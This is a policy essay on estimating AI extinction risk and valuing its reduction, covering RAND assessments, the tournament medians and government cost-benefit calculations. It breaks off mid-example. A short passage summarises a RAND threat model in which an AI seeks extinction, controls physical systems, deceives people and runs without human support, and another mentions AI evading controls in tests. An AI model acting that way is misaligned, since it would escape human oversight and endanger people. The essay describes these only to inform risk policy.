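The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risk and to report to Congress every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also include these estimates for individual threats where they are feasible and credible.

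The Act's approach suits AI better than the British method does. LEAP's forecasts for 2050, which cover a little less than 30 years, include about 40% of the risk its experts see this century, compared with 6% for those to 2030. The Act also calls for a list of threats that includes very improbable ones, so officials can't omit a danger because it lies beyond the reasonable worst case.

Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI alongside asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concludes that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. It treats AI both as a danger of its own, which could end in people losing power over their future, and as something that makes other dangers worse.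 The published findings on AI describe how harm could come about but give no official probability of an AI catastrophe. The phrase "feasible and credible" permits this omission. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from the traces of past eruptions, but there is no similar record for AI.

A later RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), avoided probabilities by design. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They found that killing everyone by any of these means would be extremely hard, but they couldn't rule it out. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, either persuade people to help or hide its actions from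 them, and keep running without human support.

These four conditions are less useful than a probability for comparing AI with other dangers, but more useful for deciding what to watch. A government can check how much physical infrastructure AI systems control, or test how well they deceive people, but it can't check whether a probability of 0.38% is correct. The conditions apply only to extinction. A system could kill a tenth of humanity without being able to survive on its own, so a government that watched only for all four together would miss lesser catastrophes.

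A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further towards an official estimate. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Testing can show how often a system evades its controls under given conditions. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from those results, officials would still have to judge how often such conditions arise outside the laboratory and whether people would contain the failure. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about these questions, which are the later steps of his argument.

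### What officials cited in 2026

The main international assessment also gives no probability of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with the backing of some 30 governments, uses forecasts chiefly to describe how capable AI might become. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or speed up sharply, and ministers can learn from it what to prepare for in each case. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

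British financial authorities have based their warnings on what current AI models can do. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement on AI and cyber security. Current models' cyber security abilities already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, and the models work much faster and at lower cost. In July the Bank repeated the warning in its financial stability report. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) quotes the Bank as saying that models are "increasingly capable of identifying and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The Bank said firms should act on the May statement.

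Incidents also prompted the new entries in the risk register, although officials do score the likelihood of each risk. The government added "digital resilience failure" after a worldwide IT outage in July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of real attacks on the sector.

Few, if any, government decisions on AI in 2026 appear to rest on a stated probability of catastrophe. Officials have good reasons to prefer evidence from incidents and tests. A bank can check for itself whether a model finds security flaws in its software, and a regulator can explain a rule based on that test without asking anyone to trust a forecaster. Using such evidence also meets much of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments give reasons people can examine.

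But this kind of evidence arrives late. In early 2024, the Lords committee expected the most immediate security risks over the next three years, including cyber attacks, to have minor to moderate effects, and a witness from a security firm told it that language models were lowering barriers without offering game-changing leaps. A little over two years later, the financial authorities described "a step-change in capability". Firms still had time to repair their software. A government that waits for an incident before preparing for loss of control may not have time to respond, so it has to rely partly on forecasts, however poor they are.

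## Calculating what a government should spend

Governments already put a monetary value on small risks of death. American agencies, for example, count the value of the lives saved when they use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a crash barrier or an air-quality rule is worth having. The same method works for a small cut in the risk of human extinction from AI. Under this test, a measure is justified if it is worth more to the country's own citizens than it costs them, even if a philanthropist could save more lives by spending the money elsewhere in the world.

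### The price of a small risk

The price placed on preventing one death is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently sets it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

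Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to obtain such figures. Economists can ask people what they would pay to be safer, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required cost-benefit analyses for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that took too little account of them.

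There are about 340 million Americans. A programme that cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 of them in expectation. Valuing each life at $14.2 million, that is worth $4.8 trillion, about a sixth of what the American economy produces in a year. This estimate excludes people in other countries and people not yet born.

Whether such a cut is possible depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The XPT medians that Hadshar reports give these values for removing the whole risk of AI extinction, before any discounting:

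| Risk removed | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | $4.8 billion | $970 billion |
| To 2050 | $1.4 trillion | $53 trillion |
| To 2100 | $18 trillion | $145 trillion |

The superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2100 differ by a factor of 3,800, although the same people were forecasting the same event. Their estimate for 2030 puts the whole risk at 0.0001%, so nobody could cut it by 0.1 percentage points. The largest figures in the table aren't realistic either. A sum of $145 trillion is about $426,000 for each American, and the value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to avoid much smaller risks, which they can afford to do.

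No programme would remove the whole risk. The philanthropic calculation used a hypothetical $1 billion programme, which on the more pessimistic assumption removed 0.1% of the risk. For the American government, using the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, its value works out like this:

1. It saves about 1,300 American lives in expectation, worth $18 billion.
2. Agencies discount future benefits, and most of this risk is decades away. If the danger from 2030 to 2050 falls in 2040 and the rest in 2075, a discount rate of 3% a year reduces the value to about $4.9 billion.
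3. Perhaps half of today's Americans will still be alive in 2075. Counting only them leaves about $3 billion.
4. At a discount rate of 7%, the value falls below $1 billion and the programme fails.

Shulman and Thornley say the White House office overseeing regulation tells agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, so the choice between them can decide whether the programme passes. An official who counted only the risk up to 2030 would value the programme at about $5 million and reject it whatever the discount rate.

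At 3%, however, the programme is worth three times its cost, even with a forecast that extinction this century is very unlikely. The same programme was far too expensive compared with GiveWell's charities. It compares better by the government's standard because the American government will pay roughly 3,000 times as much to save one of its citizens as those charities spend to save a life. A low median forecast is therefore compatible with spending a lot of money.

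### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their main risk estimates for the next century come from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

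The package includes prototype vaccines, protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs total $320 billion, but the calculation uses $400 billion to be safe. AI accounts for at most $10 billion.

They assume that all this would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that plausible, they ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they don't derive it from evidence about the individual measures. The rest is arithmetic with deliberately cautious inputs:

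1. At least five-ninths of the world's people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is comfortably more than the package's $400 billion cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even without counting people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than the original 0.1. With the larger reduction, a 3% discount rate and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. If they instead use a measure from health economics and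 value a year of healthy life at $100,000, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, which barely covers the cost.

Those three steps don't use Ord's estimates, which matter only because they make a 0.1-point cut look modest, at about a twentieth of the total risk. The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2030 at 0.85%, including events that kill as few as a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the package has to remove well over a tenth of the risk to achieve the same cut. Ord's 10% for AI also covers more than extinction, so not all of it belongs in a count of deaths. On the cautious inputs, the package isn't worthwhile if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

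The result is also a poor guide to AI spending, because AI research makes up such a small part of the cost. Pandemic measures make up most of it, and Shulman and Thornley show that these are worth buying just to prevent pandemics like Covid-19, which happen often enough to have an observed frequency. The AI research has no such support. On the same cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on it pays for itself if the research cuts the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is a tiny fraction of Ord's risk estimate but 15 times the superforecasters' estimate of the total risk of extinction from AI by 2030.

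### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and asks what share of national income should go to reducing its risk. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

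His model has one person, standing for the whole population, who divides income between consumption and reducing a single future risk of extinction. At the best split:

Spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He assumes the risk is 1% and values remaining life at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%.

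The full model needs more assumptions, because spending becomes less effective as it grows and giving up another dollar hurts more as people become poorer. In the baseline, a 1% risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones chose the 1% as a conservative figure rather than taking it from a forecasting study, and he cites the AI Impacts survey as evidence that experts take the danger seriously.

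On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
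| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

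With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the model's optimal spending is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI extinction only a 0.03% chance by 2050, so their estimate implies no spending. The AI experts' estimate of 1.1% would justify spending about a tenth of GDP if the danger is 20 years away.

That seems to contradict the $1 billion programme, which passed when assessed with the superforecasters' numbers for the whole century. The different time horizons explain part of the gap. Much of the rest arises because Jones expects spending to reduce the risk by much less. In his baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk, while the programme removes about 80 times as much even under its pessimistic assumption. If a few unusually good projects are available at the start, a government should fund them even when optimal spending in his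 model is zero.

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The model does not include limits on the supply of researchers or of projects worth funding, so I expect much of that sum would be wasted.

Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. His result is good evidence that present spending is too low if the risk is near 1%, but much weaker evidence for any particular budget.

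### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

A common objection to such calculations is that a large enough loss can justify any expense, however unlikely the loss is. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) accepts this premise and treats the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then outweighs every finite benefit, and cost-benefit analysis stops being useful. This rule would give a government no way to choose between two threats of ruin, since both would be infinitely bad.

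The loss is finite if the government counts only its present citizens. Valued at $14.2 million each, all 340 million Americans come to about $4.8 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $4.8 million. Shulman and Thornley limit themselves to present citizens partly for this reason. They think that counting every possible future person would lead governments to impose extreme costs on people now alive, and that voters would reject this. They would add only what citizens are willing to pay to benefit future generations. If each citizen were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild.

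It is harder to say whether the standard value of a life applies to very small risks. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He valued each life at $50,000, based on what people pay to avoid low-probability risks, and doubled the total to allow for future lives. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that $35,000 would have been just as defensible, and contrasts his figure with the roughly $5 million implied by workers' behaviour. The standard value seems the better guide for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, since wage studies cover risks of around 1 in 10,000. It is much less clear that it suits the superforecasters' one-in-a-million risk by 2030. Removing that risk is worth $4.8 billion at the standard value and $17 million at Posner's $50,000 per life.

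Even when the loss from a catastrophe is treated as finite, small invented numbers can justify large budgets. A programme's backers can claim that it would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points and is therefore worth $480 billion, and nobody could measure whether the risk had fallen by that much. An agency can at least require the backers to explain how the programme would work, and compare it with rival programmes whose claimed benefits are similar.

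*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that a cost-benefit argument can only show that the benefits of taking a risk outweigh the risk, not that it is negligible.

### What spending achieves and what forecasts assume

Forecasters have published estimates of the risk, but both papers have little evidence for their assumptions about how much spending would reduce it. Jones's simulations allow for some of this uncertainty, but they assume that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. Few runs therefore include spending that is a hundred times less effective than in the baseline, and none gives the first few projects an unusually large effect.

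Shulman and Thornley's reply, that their assumed cut in risk is a low bar, is more convincing for a small budget than a large one. An official can't verify that $400 billion would cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points, but may be able to judge whether $10 billion of research has a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The objection is a good reason to start with projects that need only a small effect to justify their cost.

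A forecast may also be low because the forecaster expects companies and governments to take precautions, but a cost-benefit analysis has to compare outcomes with and without a programme. According to Hadshar, the optimists in one XPT team mostly thought that regulation and control would develop if AI became dangerous. Members of another team expected the growing interest in AI safety to produce breakthroughs. Ord also assumed substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and has said his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

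Suppose the risk of extinction this century would be 2% if nobody did anything, and forecasters say 0.38% because they expect a strong response. A finance ministry considering spending beyond what forecasters expect should start from 0.38%. But if it uses 0.38% to argue for cancelling existing work, it ignores the 1.62-point reduction expected from the response, which is worth $78 trillion to Americans. Not all of that reduction depends on the government, since companies and other countries also contribute.

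The opposite mistake is to count the same work twice. If forecasters already expect the government to spend $10 billion on safety research, spending it won't bring the risk below their forecast. The ministry needs two conditional forecasts, one with the programme and one without it. The difference between them is the forecasters' best guess at the programme's effect.

### The cost of restrictions

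An analysis of an order such as the export-control directive of June 2026 would have to include the harm to Anthropic and to the people who lost access to its models.

A restriction that lowered American GDP by 1% for one year would cost about $290 billion. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the restriction would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points to be worth the cost. That reduction is less than a fiftieth of the risk superforecasters estimated through 2100, but 60 times the risk they estimated through 2030. Officials would still have to justify the restriction to the people it burdens.

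Delaying AI can also lead to deaths, and Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would soon lead to medicines that prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30,000 more deaths, the same expected number as a 0.009-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. In earlier work, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for much faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarizes and extends that work, finds a weaker case for accepting high risks if the economy can also grow without advanced AI, because people would then lose less by waiting.

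### Use by governments

No government is known to have set an AI safety budget in this way, and neither paper gives an example. Shulman and Thornley call cost-benefit analysis "underused" for catastrophes, and they think politicians have little incentive to push for prevention because few voters know about the risks. The American requirement for such analysis covers major regulations, so Congress can decide whether to fund research without it.

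The sums that governments have actually spent would not be hard to justify by this method. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the National Science Foundation, an American research funder. At the current value of a statistical life, and before discounting, those grants are worth their cost if they save 1.4 American lives in expectation. Even if the risk of extinction by 2030 is only one in a million, the grants would meet that threshold by eliminating about 0.4% of that risk.

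## Low superforecaster numbers in policy arguments

Once someone multiplies the superforecasters' 0.38% by the number of people at stake, it can justify a substantial safety budget. Quoted without that step, it sounds like a reason to worry about something else. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Superforecasters predict better than anyone else.
2. They put the chance of AI extinction below 1%.
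3. Governments and funders should therefore give it low priority.

### Who has quoted low estimates

Nobody seems to have counted how often people make this argument in policy debates. One blunt version, in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, is that superforecasters see no risk from AI, so there presumably isn't any. But online discussions are a poor guide to what officials hear. There is no well-documented case of a witness at a hearing, a consultation response or a newspaper column using the 0.38% figure to argue that the risk of extinction from AI deserves less funding or legislation. Such cases may well exist, and the lack of a clear example doesn't show that they are rare.

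The closest thing to a policy argument based on low superforecaster numbers is a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They report the tournament's medians, oppose restrictions on AI development, and say that anyone who gives weight to such estimates should prefer the forecasting experts' to the AI experts'. But they don't argue that the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is small enough to ignore. They point out that 1% and 0.01% both sound low to most people, and that with billions of lives at stake even 1% would imply drastic measures, such as raising spending by orders of magnitude. Their case against those measures depends on the estimates being unreliable, which applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

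The closest example among funders is Clancy's report for Open Philanthropy on whether to speed up science. It leaned towards the superforecasters' estimates, but it covered pandemics and left out AI.

Prominent people who have played down the risk have mostly offered their own opinions. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, a compilation of public statements, quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, as calling the likelihood "quite small" and discrimination the more likely harm. It also quotes an October 2023 X post by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, saying that the risk of extinction from AI was considerably lower than that from most other potential causes. Neither statement cites a forecaster, and LeCun's conflicts with the superforecasters' ranking, which put AI above every other cause.

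Omaar (2023) could easily have cited the number, but her statement cites no forecast. She spoke for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, at a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023, several months after the tournament's results came out. She compared fears about AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She also accepted that policymakers can't know which experts are right about AI. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to develop tests for AGI and a plan for what to do if someone builds it. This is a modest proposal, but it would still give the risk some attention.

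### Whether superforecasters predict best

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasting experts to domain experts because research has found that domain experts did worse than people trained to combine many kinds of information and avoid common biases. Most of that research covers questions that resolve within months or a few years, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

Their own essay contains a good version of this reply. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because elections are too unlike alien landings for the record to count. They apply the same reasoning to everyone who forecasts AI extinction, which must include superforecasters. If this reasoning about track records is right, they have little basis for preferring superforecasters.

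The evidence from AI doesn't support the premise. The two groups in the tournament did about equally well on the questions that have resolved, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that waiting won't settle the matter either. Someone who put the risk at 0.38% gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and someone who put it at 3% gave it a 97% chance. If humanity does survive, an observer who started out undecided between the two would favour the lower estimate by only 51 to 49.

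A policymaker might still give superforecasters extra weight because of their record elsewhere. If they get 90% of the weight and the AI experts get 10%, the weighted average of the two medians is 0.64%, well above the superforecasters' 0.38%. The average passes 1% if the experts get more than about 24%. Averaging medians is crude, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on giving the experts almost no weight.

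### Whether they put the risk below 1%

The tournament's median was below 1%, but at least a quarter of its superforecasters gave 1% or more. Other superforecasters, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave higher numbers for related questions. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* adds that they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, not counting the risk from AGI that arrives later.

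That is compatible with the 0.38%, because existential catastrophe is broader than extinction and the period is a century longer. But the two sets of forecasts also seem to rest on different expectations about the technology. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* links the tournament's low figures to the 3.75% chance its superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070. Transformative AI and AGI are defined differently, which explains some of the gap between 3.75% and 40%. Still, the two projects finished only seven months apart, and anyone who writes that "superforecasters think" something about AI should specify which group of superforecasters they mean.

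The 0.38% could also be far too high. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* accepted that superforecasters would be less sensitive to the change, but pointed out that even a much smaller effect would matter a great deal. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000. The $1 billion programme would then fail the American government's cost-benefit test even if it removed 1% of the risk. The published result covers only the public, so this effect on superforecasters is hypothetical. If it were demonstrated, it would be a much better argument for low priority than the 0.38% is.

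### Whether a risk below 1% deserves low priority

In the tournament, forecasters gave AI a higher chance of causing human extinction than any other threat. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, more than a third of that. This share is only rough, because medians from separate questions needn't add up. A government that ranked extinction threats by these forecasts would put AI at the top.

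Ranking AI low requires comparing the cost of reducing its risk with the cost of reducing problems that don't threaten extinction, such as malaria or road deaths. At a 0.38% risk, a $1 billion programme that removes 0.1% of that risk was poor value for a philanthropist who counts only people now alive, but worth about three times its cost to the American government at a 3% discount rate. The third premise is therefore reasonable for some philanthropists but wrong for a government that values its citizens' lives at $14.2 million each.

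A low estimate does more to weaken the case for costly restrictions. A restriction that lowers American GDP by 1% for a year has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points to be worth its cost. That is 0.2% of the total risk by 2100 using the experts' median estimate, and 1.6% using the superforecasters'. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' number can fairly demand that a restriction remove eight times as large a share of the risk, but they would still have to estimate how much it removes.

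### Opposite headlines from one tournament

A newspaper could use the tournament's medians to write any of these headlines without a factual error:

| Possible headline | Figure |
|---|---|
| Top forecasters: one-in-a-million chance that AI wipes us out by 2030 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2030: 0.0001% |
| AI extinction this century very unlikely, superforecasters find | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100: 0.38% |
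| AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction, superforecasters find | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100: 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons |
| AI experts see 3% chance of human extinction | AI experts, extinction by 2100: 3% |
| One-in-eight chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, experts warn | AI experts, catastrophe by 2100: 12% |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of 120,000. The second and third headlines both use 0.38% but give opposite impressions, because one compares it with 100% and the other with other causes of extinction.

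Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a post on a personal blog, begins by preferring superforecasters to domain experts because superforecasters have a better record, which is the first premise of the argument for low priority. The post still concludes that AI is a genuine concern and ranks high on the list of threats.

By contrast, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of human extinction from AI this century as "near 3 per cent", which was the median of 29 AI experts. The 88 superforecasters, who made up three-quarters of respondents, had a median about one-eighth as high.

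### Ways to misread the figure

A speaker who gives 0.38% as "the risk from AI" leaves out every outcome in which at least 5,000 people survive. The superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was nearly six times as high. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify as such a catastrophe, since Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades.

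The sceptics' 0.12% estimate for "existential catastrophe" in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is even easier to misread, because the organisers defined the term narrowly. They counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently ruled a billion people in a working economy would not count. The same sceptics gave a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe.

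Another mistake is to present old forecasts as current. Anyone who writes in 2026 that superforecasters "put" the risk of extinction at 0.38% is reporting forecasts from October 2022. The date matters little for catastrophe by 2100, because that estimate has barely changed, but it matters a lot for catastrophe by 2030, because that estimate has risen tenfold. An updated extinction estimate might not be higher. In a smaller study that METR published in August 2025, superforecasters gave a median of 0.15% for 2100, but the organisers had asked for an intuitive impression instead of a detailed forecast.

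People also treat a median as a consensus. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts in the tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so "AI experts say 3%" leaves out almost all of the disagreement. The superforecasters' estimates were closer together in absolute terms, but their lower quartile was too close to zero to see on the tournament's chart, so they may have disagreed just as much in relative terms.

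The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose participants for their disagreement, so the group medians can't represent the consensus of any profession. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and some later discussions present the sceptics' median of 0.12% as the view of superforecasters in general. A reader on Astral Codex Ten argued that anyone who picks the most sceptical superforecasters and the most worried safety experts shouldn't be surprised that they still disagree afterwards.

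The hardest mistake to spot is arguing against precautions with a forecast that depends on them. The number looks the same whether or not it depends on precautions, so a reader has to check the forecaster's reasons. LeCun's low estimate was for a world without strong regulation, so he could consistently use it to oppose regulation. But his stated reason was that "we have agency in this". If he meant that people will choose to build AI carefully, nobody can use his estimate to tell developers that care is unnecessary. The tournament's forecasts were not conditional on the presence or absence of regulation. Some participants expected regulation and others may not have, and the median combines all their forecasts.

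### High estimates quoted for urgency

Most of the same mistakes occur in arguments for doing more. A familiar claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The AI Impacts surveys provide some basis for this, but only one in ten answered the latest survey, and the question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment. The claim also omits that the question had no end date, so readers may assume the danger is close.

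Survey medians do appear in public arguments for urgency. In *The Conversation*, Shafiabady, an Australian computer scientist who strongly believes AI poses an existential threat, cited surveys of machine-learning researchers. In a 2023 *Time* op-ed calling for a halt to large training runs, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, linked to a survey of risk estimates.

Surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses are weak evidence about the size of the risk, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. They are better evidence that serious concern extends beyond a few activists, which may be all that a legislator deciding whether to hold a hearing needs to know. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in thinking that policymakers should ignore these surveys.

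Personal estimates are harder to use. While Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she said that her probability of doom was 15%. She offered the figure as a sign of optimism about technology, though it often appears alongside warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. By their standard, an optimist would say about 0.015%, so even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 25 times too high. They report Khan's figure without a definition of doom or a date, so it is impossible to say how far she disagreed with anyone.

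They describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Khan's 15% fits that description well, since "I'm fairly optimistic" would have served just as well.

Calling a risk "intolerable" can hide a change in the threshold for catastrophe. IDM says that many risk-governance frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable", and that a risk this high would normally make mitigation mandatory. It was reporting the Delphi study, which counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. The next paragraph gives the 3% figure for extinction. A reader who merges the two could conclude that experts see a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030, which neither study found.

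Both sides also appeal to forecasting skill. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay complained that the government was ignoring physical dangers and moving too slowly. He introduced himself as having ranked in the top 2% of forecasters in a recent competition. Anyone who argues that skill on short-run questions shouldn't settle the matter when superforecasters are reassuring should apply the same standard to Jay's ranking.

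The clearest examples from legislatures in 2025 appeal to authority or uncertainty instead of giving a probability. Beall (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 25 June that the world was in a race against its own creation, artificial superintelligence, and that Nobel laureates "speak in unison of existential risk". Claiming unanimity avoids false precision, but it can mislead as badly as an isolated percentage, and AI experts' published estimates differ widely. When a member of the House of Lords asked the British government on 17 December how it assessed the risks of superintelligence, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the technology department, began by referring to "considerable debate and uncertainty". Other speakers in 2025 and 2026 may have quoted figures, but nobody appears to have counted those either.

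### What an accurate citation states

A short citation can prevent most of these mistakes. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* repeats two sentences from The Economist that give both groups' medians for both catastrophe and extinction by the end of the century. A reader can see at once that the groups disagree and that the threshold matters. For use in a policy argument, a citation should state:

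- who made the forecast, how many of them there were, and how the organisers chose them
- the exact event, including how many people die or survive
- the date by which it would happen
- when the forecasters last updated their answers
- whether the figure is a median or a mean, and how widely the answers varied
- any condition attached, such as AGI arriving by 2070, and whether forecasters could assume future precautions
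- what other groups said when they answered the same question

In a tournament that closed in October 2022, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. About three-quarters of them said 1% or less. The median among 29 AI experts was 3%. Both groups could take into account any precautions they expected governments and companies to adopt.

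## Deciding whether to pay for more forecasting

A funder who finds the published estimates too uncertain to act on can pay for better ones. Economists define the value of information as how much better a decision will be, on average, with the information than without it. A new forecast is worth buying if this value exceeds its price. Even an accurate forecast is worth nothing to the funder if it can't change any decision.

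Suppose a funder counts only people alive today and has $100 million to spend on either health or AI safety. Health grants would save about 22,000 lives, at roughly $4,500 each. The same money spent on AI safety would pay for a tenth of the hypothetical $1 billion programme and remove 0.01% of the risk of extinction. The funder thinks there is an 80% chance that this risk is 0.38% and a 20% chance that it is 10%.

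1. The AI money saves about 3,000 lives if the risk is 0.38% and 80,000 if it is 10%. The average is 18,400, so the funder chooses health.
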